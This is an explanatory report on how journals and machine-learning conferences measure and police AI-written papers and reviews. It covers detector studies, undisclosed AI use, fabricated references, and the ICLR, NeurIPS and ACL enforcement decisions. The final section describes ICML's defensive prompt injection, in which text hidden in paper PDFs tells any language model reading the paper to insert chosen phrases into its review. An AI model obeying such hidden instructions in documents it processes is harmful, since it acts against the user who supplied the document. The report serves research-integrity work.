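Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used both kinds of method on the same literature. In October 2025 arXiv had stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, on the grounds that too many were machine-written. The two researchers first applied Liang's estimator to abstracts from 2020 to 2022, almost all written before ChatGPT's release. It classified 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers as machine-written, evidently because reviews use more of the vocabulary it associates with machines. Pangram flagged none of these early papers. After correcting Liang's method for the false positives, they estimated that 28.2% of reviews and 18.9% of other papers were machine-written in 2025. Pangram's figures were 43.3% and 23.3%. Reviews had the higher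 rate, but there were almost six times as many machine-written papers of other kinds, which arXiv's new rule did not affect.

| Study | Texts | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Sentences a model substantially changed | 22.5% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, early 2024 | Abstracts a model affected at all, minimum | 11% |
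| She | Papers in 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Papers with at least one passage flagged by Pangram | 12.4% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science abstracts other than reviews, 2025 | Abstracts classified as machine-written | 18.9% or 23.3% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, December 2025 | Abstracts a model affected at all | 68% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, December 2025 | Papers a model affected anywhere | 89% |

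Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. If every author in a field had a model rewrite one sentence in ten, counting sentences would give 10% and counting affected papers would give 100%. A detector that judges whole passages might find nothing, because no passage would be mostly machine-written. The amount of text examined also affects the result. In December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of language models in 32% of 255-word extracts from methods sections but in 54% of complete methods sections. She left methods sections out. Selective journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, where flagged passages were rare, also make up a larger part of that sample than of PubMed Central. Publication delays also affect the results, because a journal article may appear six to twelve months after its authors wrote it, whereas a preprint appears within weeks.

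The figures of 12.4% and 89% are therefore compatible. By the end of 2025 most biomedical authors probably used a language model somewhere in a paper, but only a minority published long passages that a model had written.

### What happened to one journal's submissions

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) could study rejected papers as well as published ones because they made up the AI task force of the management journal *Organization Science*. For *More Versus Better*, they ran Pangram on the abstracts of all 6,957 new submissions since January 2021. Submissions rose by 42% between 2022–23 and 2024–25, while the number with little sign of AI fell, so papers with AI-assisted abstracts account for the whole increase. By February 2026, these papers were the majority of submissions.

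Writing quality fell by the main measure, Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that gives lower scores to text with long sentences and words of many syllables. The average abstract in January 2026 scored 1.28 standard deviations below the average in January 2021. Abstracts with higher Pangram scores were harder to read and contained more jargon. Difficult prose is not necessarily bad in an academic journal, however, and the machine-written abstracts did better on some other measures, with fewer passive constructions, less hedging and more specific detail.

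The editors' decisions are better evidence of quality, because editors judge the research as well as the writing. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release.

| Pangram score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

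Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the editors recognised these papers as machine-written. Light use of AI did no visible harm, but papers with heavily machine-written abstracts rarely got through. The model may not have made those papers worse, because the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared submissions by the same author. Authors who write weaker papers may rely on models more, or models may let them submit papers they would once have left unfinished. The second explanation fits the finding that the increase was larger at business schools that had published more in a well-known list of journals after a ranking began to count that list.

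### Why almost nobody discloses AI use

Most journals allow authors to use language models if they disclose it. He and Bu (2025), two researchers at Peking University, tested whether such rules have any effect. For *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, they collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and 2 allowed it without disclosure. The researchers found no policy for the other 1,529. They then applied Liang's method to the abstracts of 5.2 million papers these journals had published since 2021. The machine-written share grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

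They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. They found 76, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. They calculated that even then, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

The ratio of 40 to 1 is approximate because it compares an estimated share of machine-written content, about 17%, with a share of papers. The search covered methods sections and acknowledgements, so it could miss disclosures that some journals want just before the references, in a cover letter or in the submission system. Some of the papers also needed no disclosure, because many policies exempt basic corrections. The method cannot exclude these papers because it does not distinguish polishing from drafting.

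A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that the authors had not used AI and were wrongly suspected. Surveys make this unlikely as a general explanation. Most researchers surveyed by Wiley said they used language models for writing, and this evidence doesn't depend on a detector. The six papers in She's study that appeared to be entirely machine-written are also hard to explain as false positives or light polishing. None of them disclosed any AI use, although nearly all the journals in that study required disclosure.

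He and Bu offer two main explanations. The first is that authors don't know the rules or can't tell what counts as AI use. The rules are new and vary in strictness. IOP Publishing, for example, only encourages authors to be transparent, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026). The second explanation is stigma, as authors fear that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality or examine the paper more harshly. He and Bu cite earlier research in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI.

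The study did not question any authors, so it can't show which explanation matters more. About two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals that had a policy, and about 70% of the journals had one. Authors therefore seem no more likely to disclose when a journal asks them to, as either explanation would predict. Stigma may explain why authors who know the rules don't disclose, since disclosure could harm them and keeping quiet carries almost no risk. An estimate for a whole set of papers can't identify individual offenders, and a detector score for a single paper is open to dispute.

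### Checking references instead of style

A journal can also check whether a paper's content is true, rather than examine its style. References are the easiest part to check, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. Language models sometimes invent references that look normal, with a plausible title, the names of real experts and a recent date. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot had added an invented reference to a commentary he was using it to polish. He had checked all the references but missed the invented one, which a journal editor found.

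Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for such references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, the social science server SSRN and PubMed Central. They checked the titles of 111 million references for close matches in two large scholarly databases, and about 5% had none. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works, such as news articles, and to re-extract badly parsed titles. This cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search reduced it further.

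Some references remained unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, because of typing errors and obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase over the earlier rate, as the excess-word method does. By August 2025 this increase had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most were spread thinly across many papers, and they were more common in papers whose wording showed signs of AI use. About 79% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and 85% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints were still there when a journal published the paper.

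In *Fabricated citations*, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz and colleagues tried to identify individual fabricated references using automatic matching, a language model and human reviewers. Of 97.1 million references, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Review articles, which doctors rely on when they write clinical guidelines, had about 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles. Rock-Torcivia's *Analyses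 find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (2026) reports that journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the affected papers, and never because of the references.

The two studies' estimates differ widely. A paper in Zhao's PubMed Central sample has about 51 references, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's figure for early 2026 is 57 per 10,000 papers. His team left out references without a PubMed identifier and, according to Practical Neurology, did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, so its figure is a minimum. Zhao's estimate assumes that ordinary errors did not become more common after 2022, and it may also count references to real papers whose titles a model garbled beyond recognition.

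Neither study proves that language models were the cause, and Topaz also mentions paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and weak checks at journals. But the timing fits, since invented references increased sharply from mid-2024, about when papers written with the new chatbots would have made it through peer review.

### The rejections at ACL 2026

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs one of the main conferences on language technology, and in 2026 it enforced a check of this kind on a large scale. Reviewers had already found non-existent references in some submissions, which the organisers rejected. In final checks, the organisers found such references in more than 100 accepted papers. According to ACL's statement, an automated system flagged possible problems, and senior members of the programme committee then confirmed by hand that the references did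 not exist. The conference withdrew all these acceptances, even though the papers had passed peer review and some authors might already have booked their travel. Authors could resubmit only through the normal process.

The conference's policy treats a non-existent reference as a violation whether a person or a model produced it, so the conference did not have to establish who or what had written the text. An accused author can refute the charge by producing the cited paper, whereas no comparable evidence can refute a detector score.

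In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) had already found about 300 papers with invented references at the association's conferences, half of them at EMNLP 2025. EMNLP is using GPTZero's software to check every reference in every submission to its 2026 meeting, and senior committee members verify whatever it flags. According to GPTZero, one unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar all the paper's authors from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

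People disagree about whether one false reference justifies rejecting a paper. An outside analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted in 2025 by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) says the conference's board was unsure what to do, and raises the question of what such a reference reveals about the rest of a paper. Another post, *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, quotes a colleague who considers them little more than typos that don't affect the conclusions. The post suggests that many references were always perfunctory, and that long lists served mainly to show that an author had made the effort to study the literature.

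A retraction at *PNAS* supports part of this objection. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the journal retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026 because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. Its authors explained that they had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers to turn into formatted references and had not checked the result. If so, they had chosen real sources, and the tool replaced them with invented ones. Topaz describes a surgical paper in which 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fabricated. One false reference shows that the authors did not check that entry, while a mostly false list casts doubt on whether they used any literature.

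Checking for fabricated references would miss nearly all machine-written papers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models affected 89% of biomedical papers in late 2025, but a few weeks later Topaz's team found a fabricated reference in only one paper in 277. Authors can also run the same check before they submit. This would undermine it as a test of authorship, but it still gives the journal what it wants, which is a correct reference list.

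But the databases behind the check are becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent works that other papers cite. Their procedure accepted a reference if several papers cited the same title, so it would accept an invented reference that enough authors had copied. They also think invented references are less common than real papers cited for claims they do not make. A title search cannot find those errors, because someone has to compare the claim with the cited paper.

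## Detector scores as evidence: reviews at ICLR and position papers at NeurIPS

Most machine-written text contains no fault as easy to confirm as a nonexistent reference, so an institution that wants to act against it has to decide how much a detector score is worth. Two leading machine-learning conferences used scores differently for their 2026 meetings. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used them to tell its organisers which reviews to look at, while NeurIPS used them to reject submissions to its position paper track.

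### The 21% figure at ICLR

ICLR makes its reviews public, and in November 2025 authors began sharing reviews that a model seemed to have written. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects several. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because a model had mistaken the figures for blank areas. Another had pasted in a chatbot's answer, introductory remarks included. The researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty to anyone who would measure the problem, and Pangram accepted.

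In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (2025), Bradley Emi, one of Pangram's makers, classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. He gave the total number of reviews as 70,000, but ICLR later counted 76,139, and 15,899 is 21% of that.

ICLR let reviewers use a model to improve the grammar and clarity of a review if they disclosed it. A reviewer who had a model write the whole review risked breaching the conference's code of ethics, because she would be presenting the model's output as her own opinion and might be breaking the paper's confidentiality. The 21% of reviews flagged as entirely machine-written is therefore the relevant figure, rather than the larger share with some AI involvement.

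Emi used a Pangram model called EditLens, which estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. Its developers measured how much AI-edited texts differed from the human originals, then trained EditLens to estimate that difference from the edited text alone. It sorts texts into five categories: fully human, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated.

As a control, Emi ran EditLens on ICLR's 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT existed. It misclassified about one in 1,000 as lightly edited, one in 5,000 as moderately edited and one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that people wrote very few of the 15,899 reviews unaided. But the control included no human reviews polished with AI in the ways ICLR allowed, so it could not show how EditLens classifies them.

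Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave papers higher scores. He argued that if reviewers were only using a model to reword their own opinions, the scores would be the same, so they must be leaving the judgement to it too. Another possible explanation is that reviewers in a hurry are both more lenient and more likely to use a model. The blog post adds that earlier analyses had found AI-generated reviews to be harsher than human ones, and that EditLens had missed some reviews that a model had clearly written.

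### What ICLR did with its own scores

A day after Pangram's post, ICLR said it would use detectors to find suspicious papers and reviews. Because detectors can be wrong, it would act against a paper only if an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers) found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected.

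According to ICLR's later retrospective, the organisers ran two detectors on every review and emailed the area chairs about those that both had flagged as entirely machine-written. The area chairs were to treat this as one sign of low quality, much like a review that is only a few lines long. Reviewers lose their place in the reviewing pool if area chairs repeatedly report them for low-quality reviews. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who made reasonable judgements but used a model to write them up.

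They were equally cautious with invented references. Their software wrongly flagged many genuine ones, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. So at least three people checked each suspect paper before the conference could reject it, and authors could appeal.

With this approach, a false flag on a review takes some of an area chair's time but does the reviewer little harm, provided that the area chair reads the review with an open mind. The flag could still prejudice the area chair, who might dismiss as filler a paragraph they would otherwise have accepted. The approach also lets a reviewer who never read the paper escape any penalty if the model wrote a sensible review, although she broke the rule more completely than someone who wrote a bad review herself.

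### How detectors classify polished reviews

Saha and colleagues ran the test missing from Pangram's control. They started with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers, all from 2017 or earlier, and had language models produce reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. In the version with the least input, the model received only the paper and the conference's guidelines, sometimes with general advice on reviewing. In an intermediate version, it expanded about 163 words of a reviewer's key points into a review of 679 words. In the version that polishing rules allow, it received a complete human review, without the paper, and instructions to improve the language and keep the content. The researchers discarded polished reviews that were more than a quarter longer than the original. They also added 2,000 reviews that they had run through a commercial paraphrasing tool, which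 brought the collection to 50,156 reviews.

The table shows results from the harder part of the test, which used five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least four prompts for each kind of review. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", and only "AI" counts as a flag here. The researchers set thresholds for the three zero-shot detectors so that none of them flagged any review in a separate human-written set.

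| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% | 46.0% | 21.6% |
| The same, with reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% | 40.9% | 22.3% |
| Model expanded a reviewer's notes | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| Human review polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
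| Human review | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pangram and GPTZero detected 98.3% and 95.8% of the fully machine-written reviews over the first two rows, but they also labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the permitted, polished reviews "AI". Log-likelihood and Binoculars labelled very few of the polished reviews "AI", but only because they also missed most of the machine-written ones.

The error rate depends heavily on which model polished the review. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, an open model from China. GPTZero flagged 9.2% of the Qwen reviews. The rate also depends on the type of help. When the researchers accepted every correction that the writing tool Grammarly suggested for 100 reviews, Pangram labelled none of them "AI". Reviews translated into another language and back were flagged more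 often, at rates from about 1% to at least 4.5%, which matters for reviewers who draft in their own language and then translate.

One of the wrongly flagged reviews shows why this happens. The reviewer had written, "The results is quite surprising, and analysis is quite thorough." The model corrected the grammar, replaced several words and rearranged the rest of the passage, but left the verdict on the paper unchanged. Pangram labelled the original human and the polished version "AI". That label is defensible as a judgement of the wording, much of which was now the model's, but the rule is about who assessed the paper.

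Reviewers can also break the rule by accident. If they attach the paper, set a generous word limit or forget to ask the model to keep the content unchanged, the model tends to add new points. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews from such careless prompts "AI". The researchers manually checked the flagged reviews behind the 3.1% and found no new technical content, so Pangram had mislabelled them.

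A conference has the paper that a reviewer would have given to the model, so it might be able to do better than a general-purpose detector. Saha and colleagues tried several ways of using the paper. Giving it to the zero-shot detectors helped two of them catch more machine-written reviews, but those two also flagged more of the polished ones. When the researchers instead compared each review with 45 that models had written about the same paper, they wrongly flagged at least 4% of the polished reviews. A classifier trained on peer reviews wrongly flagged only 1.4% and caught nearly all the machine-written ones. However, a conference cannot know which models its reviewers will use next year, and when the researchers left Qwen out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen had polished.

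### Why a polishing rule is hard to enforce

Suppose 20,000 of ICLR's reviews were human reviews that a model had carefully polished. At an error rate of 3.1%, Pangram would label 620 of them "AI". That is only about 4% of the 15,899 flagged reviews, but the scores would not show which ones they were. If the conference punished every flagged reviewer, it would punish hundreds of people for doing what its rules allowed. Saha and colleagues conclude that such rules are currently unenforceable, which is right if the detector score is the only evidence. ICLR could still enforce part of its rule by looking for false statements in the reviews.

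If a conference banned language models completely, it could also act on the "Mixed" label, because polishing would no longer be permitted. Enforcement would still be patchy, because Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human". GPTZero did so for only 10.5%, but it also wrongly flagged human reviews. A ban would mainly catch careless reviewers, and it would deprive others of legitimate help. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, banned models for some of its reviewers, used a different method to find offenders, and rejected 497 papers as a result, according to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026).

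Saha and colleagues also think that the 21% figure overstates how many ICLR reviews were fully AI-generated. Even if every reviewer had carefully polished a human-written review, an error rate of 3.1% would account for only about 3 of the 21 percentage points. Careless polishing could explain more. The largest uncertainty is over reviewers who read the paper, wrote down their main points and had a model turn them into prose. Pangram labels more than 90% of such reviews "AI", and nobody knows how many there were at ICLR.

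The comparison is inexact because Saha and colleagues used a later version of Pangram with three labels, whereas Emi sorted reviews into five categories. He may have counted as heavily edited some reviews that their test would have labeled "AI". Even so, the 21% is best read as an estimate of the share of reviews worded mostly by a model. The share of reviewers who let a model judge the paper for them is probably lower.

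### How NeurIPS scored its position papers

Position papers argue for a view, and the chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track decided that in 2026 people should write those arguments themselves. Authors could use AI in their research, but in the paper itself they could use it only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They had to state how they used AI and attest that they followed the rule. The main conference had a different policy.

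The NeurIPS chairs explained in their post (2026) that machine-written text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers to do the checking. They accepted that an author might verify every line and have the model rephrase only her own ideas, but readers cannot tell this from the paper and have to take her word for it. Because so many submissions appeared to break the rule, the chairs thought they could not rely on authors' declarations.

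They used Pangram, which divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. A window is flagged if that probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged, so a paper with 18 of 20 windows flagged scores 90%. A score of 100% does not mean that a model wrote every word, because a window can be flagged even if a human wrote part of it.

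Of 969 submissions, 273 scored 100%. The chairs found this number surprisingly high and ran the same software on papers from other years and venues. One venue was FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble many position papers.

| Venue and year | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT, 2022 (159 papers) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
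| FAccT, 2025 (204 papers) | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 (996 papers) | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 (996 papers) | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 (536 papers) | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 (971 papers) | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

The 2022 papers are the most useful comparison because they predate ChatGPT. None of the 159 scored even 50%, so Pangram does not simply mistake academic argument for machine text, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.9%. The low 2025 figures for FAccT are harder to interpret because they cover only accepted papers, while the NeurIPS figures cover submissions. Editors at *Organization Science* rejected most submissions with heavily machine-written abstracts, and FAccT's reviewers may have filtered out similar papers.

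The chairs worried that a few model-edited sentences could cause the detector to flag a large window of text. They therefore tried smaller windows, first on ten position papers they had ChatGPT write and then on the submissions.

| Window size | ChatGPT papers scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 10 of 10 | 42.7% | 28.2% |
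| About 100 words | 7 of 10 | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| About 50 words | 0 of 10 | not reported | not reported |

With windows of 50 words, Pangram missed so much that none of the ten papers written by ChatGPT reached 90%. The chairs switched from larger windows to 100 words, which cut the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of this drop occurred because Pangram became less sensitive, since three of the ten ChatGPT papers also fell below 90%. But if all the high-scoring submissions had been like those ten papers, the share would have fallen only to about 30%. Many of them therefore probably mixed machine-written text with human passages that the larger windows had hidden. Ten papers from one chatbot are too few to be sure, but the smaller windows spared many authors whose papers were only partly machine-written.

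### From scores to rejections

In June 2026 the chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) without review, normally with no right of appeal. For 123 more, they asked the authors to prove that they had followed the rule.

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, no appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected, no appeal | 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone with at least one scoring this high | 79 |
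| Rejected, no appeal | 50% or more | Authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 |
| Proof required | 80% to under 90% | None | 123 |

These numbers don't seem to match the results for 100-word windows. The 12.7% of 971 papers that scored at least 90% would be about 123 papers, but the chairs list only 77 at that threshold. The other 46 may be among the papers with a further condition, since a paper that scored 95% and whose author had another rejected paper could go in either row. The chairs do not say how they assigned such papers. Oddly, authors also had to provide proof for 123 papers, though the two groups have no papers in common. The matching number could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

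If the 46 papers are in the other rows, the score alone was enough to reject 123 of the 178 papers, and the outcome depended on the further conditions for the remaining 55. The chairs' supporting evidence would then have mattered less than it appears to from the table.

The chairs also tested whether permitted uses of AI would trigger a flag. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 make changes ranging from proofreading to a complete rewrite of the argument. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted edits, but did flag those produced by clearly forbidden uses. When the model completed a human passage, Pangram never flagged the result if the model had written 20% or less of it.

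Ten passages are too few to reveal a small error rate. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3.1% of polished passages, as it did with the reviews, a test of ten would find no errors 73% of the time. Even a true rate of 26% would be compatible with finding no errors, at 95% confidence. The choice of model may also have reduced false flags, because OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the fewest among the five models Saha and colleagues used for polishing. The chairs noted the small number of samples but still took the tests as a sign that papers with very high scores had broken the rule.

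The best argument for the chairs' decision, however, is that a rejection required many flags. If a human paper had 50 windows, all polished by a model, and each window had a 3.1% chance of a false flag, the paper would get one or two flags on average. Even the most lenient threshold for rejection required flags on half the windows, and the chance of 25 or more false flags would be practically zero if the errors were independent. Saha and colleagues make this point about the NeurIPS decisions and say their results need not contradict those decisions.

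But the errors may not be independent, since an author has one style and probably polishes the whole paper with the same model. Sadasivan and colleagues raised the same objection about texts from one source. Suppose polishing leads to flags in every window for 3.1% of authors and in none for everyone else. The average error per window would still be 3.1%, but 3.1% of polished papers would score 100%. If 500 of the submissions were human papers with permitted polishing, the chairs would wrongly reject about 15 of them. In practice, the errors are probably neither fully independent nor fully dependent. We can't tell how dependent they are from Saha and colleagues' reviews, because most of those fit into a single window. The chairs could have measured this by having several models polish all 159 FAccT papers from 2022 and scoring the results.

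Correlated errors also weaken one of the further conditions, that an author has two papers that scored above 80%. If Pangram mistakes her style for machine-written text, it will do so in both papers, so the second score adds little evidence to the first.

A different objection to the condition about declarations is that it lowered the threshold for rejection for authors who truthfully said they had used no AI. A paper whose author declared no AI use was rejected at a score of 50%, whereas one whose author declared some use was safe up to 80% unless other conditions applied. About 600 papers scored at least 50% with the smaller windows, so around 300 of them went on to review. If an author really had written her paper alone, the score was the only evidence against her word. But none of the 159 papers from before ChatGPT scored that high, so the "no AI" statement was probably false in most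 of the 22 cases. It might still have been a small lie, since an author who had a model polish her whole paper and did not mention it would have broken the duty to declare AI use but not the limit on it.

Authors also had little means of challenging a score, because Pangram's software is proprietary and they cannot see why it flagged a passage. The chairs relied on Pangram alone for scores, whereas ICLR notified area chairs only when two detectors agreed. A second detector would have been useful, given how often Pangram and GPTZero disagreed about newspaper articles. It would not have removed every error, because polishing that causes an error in one detector may well cause one in another.

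In reply to such objections, the chairs acknowledged that there would be borderline cases and said they had set the thresholds to keep false positives low. Their main argument was that reviewers and organisers should not have to work out which heavy users of AI had used it responsibly, and that authors who choose to use it heavily should keep records and be able to show them. This is a reasonable demand of authors who did use AI heavily, but those a detector flags wrongly did not use it that way.

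### Version history as proof

The authors of the 123 papers that needed proof had until 15 June 2026, about two weeks, to supply what is known as a provenance record, meaning evidence of how a text came to be. The chairs asked for a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history. In it, the authors had to identify three versions:

- one from before they used AI, which already contained the substance of the paper
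- one from immediately after the most substantial AI edits
- the paper as submitted

They also had to analyse the changes between versions to show that the AI had added no substantive content between the first two and that people had checked its work between the last two. The chairs said they might accept well-argued equivalents. Authors who did not want to appeal could withdraw their papers.

This evidence bears much more directly on the question than a detector score does. If an argument was complete on 3 May and a model reworded it on 4 May, comparing the two versions shows what the model contributed. The comparison can clear an author whose final text looks entirely machine-written, which no analysis of that text alone could do. It also makes polishing rules easier to apply, because the chairs can check whether the content changed.

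However, the track's AI policy had asked for a declaration, not a version history, so an author who wrote on her own computer and saved over the same file had nothing to send. The required format also assumed that the author had used AI. Someone whom Pangram had flagged by mistake had no version "after AI" and had to hope that the chairs would accept a complete history of human edits instead. A version history is harder to fake than a declaration, but it shows only when words entered a document. It can't show where they came from, since a person can type out text that a model composed elsewhere.

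The chairs also restricted this route in a way that made mistakes harder to find. An author whose paper scored 89% could save it with a convincing history, but an author with the same history and a score of 91% normally could not. The chairs reasoned that high scores were sufficient proof. Accepting histories for all 301 papers would have meant some extra reading for the organisers, but it would have given every author with good records a chance to correct an error. The chairs expect conferences to ask for such records routinely in future, which would at least give authors notice to keep them.

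NeurIPS does not appear to have published the outcome of the appeals. None of the seven items in its newsletter of 8 November (NeurIPS, 2026), four weeks before the conference was due to open, concerns them. Other organisers would benefit from knowing how many authors sent a version history and how many of those authors' papers stayed under consideration. Nearly all tests of detectors use texts that researchers produced for the purpose, whereas these 123 papers came from real authors with a reason to defend themselves. Each successful appeal would document a case in which a paper scored between 80% and 90% although its authors had followed the rule.

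## Hidden instructions that caught reviewers at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also punished people in 2026 for breaking a rule about language models, but without judging anyone's style. The organisers used a hidden-instruction test. In the papers they sent to reviewers, they hid an instruction for any language model given the paper to include certain phrases in its answer. They later searched the reviews for those phrases.

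### Two policies for reviewers

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that, of 74 past reviewers who answered a survey, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban on language models in reviewing and about 30% a policy that allowed some use. The organisers decided to run both policies.

Under the ban, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, except unknowingly through tools such as web search or a spell checker. Under the permissive policy, they could use one to understand the paper, look up related work and polish their own text, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest points to raise or draft the review. The organisers knew that allowing polishing would rule out some detection tools.

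Authors could insist on the ban for their paper, and did so for 29% of papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 16% of 16,824 reviewers said they preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and 50% would accept either. ICML says it put no reviewer who preferred the permissive policy under the ban. Area chairs later recruited another 486 reviewers, all under the ban.

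ICML could therefore say that it punished only people who had agreed not to use a model. But about 70% of the reviewers under the ban had said only that they would accept either policy. Anyone whose own paper required the ban also had to be willing to follow it. The reviewing website showed reviewers their policy and repeated it on every assigned paper. Even so, two months after the reviewing, 10% of those who answered a survey question about their policy were unsure which one had applied to them.

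### How the test worked

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added text to the paper's PDF that a model reads but a person does not see, instructing the model to include both phrases in the review. Software searched each submitted review for its paper's two phrases. A person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

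The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance that the organisers would draw any given pair is about 1 in 14 billion. But a review can contain many pairs by coincidence, and the conference was checking about 53,000 reviews under the ban. The more useful figure is the family-wise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole collection, which ICML put at 1 in 10,000.

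The statistical guarantee comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of them, Nihar Shah, was ICML's scientific integrity chair. Their proof treats the human-written reviews as fixed, whatever they happen to say, and the choice of phrase as the only random event. Take the simpler case of one phrase per paper. If a review contains k of the W phrases in the dictionary, the chance that the organisers drew one of those k is k/W. The chance of at least one false flag can't exceed the sum of these chances over all reviews:

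family-wise error rate ≤ Σ k / W

With two phrases, a review containing k dictionary phrases adds k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and W becomes 14.4 billion. ICML did not publish the calculation behind its figure, but a rate of 0.0001 would correspond to about 27 pairs per review, roughly the number in a review that contains eight dictionary phrases by chance. The dictionary therefore probably consisted of phrases ordinary enough not to look strange in a review.

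The sum also solves a problem with the usual correction for multiple tests, which divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. In one version of their method, Rao and colleagues had the model cite an invented work, with a surname and year drawn from 109,989 combinations. To keep the family-wise error rate below 5% across 10,000 reviews, the usual correction would allow each review an error of 5 in a million. But the error for a single match is at least 1 in 109,989, or about 9 in a million, so the organisers could not flag anyone. The bound above avoids this problem because it depends only on how often dictionary phrases occur in total, and most human reviews contain none of these citations. If there are too many, the organisers can exclude some reviews or phrases, provided they do so before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper. Rao and colleagues got no false positives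 when they ran their tests on more than ten thousand reviews of papers without hidden instructions.

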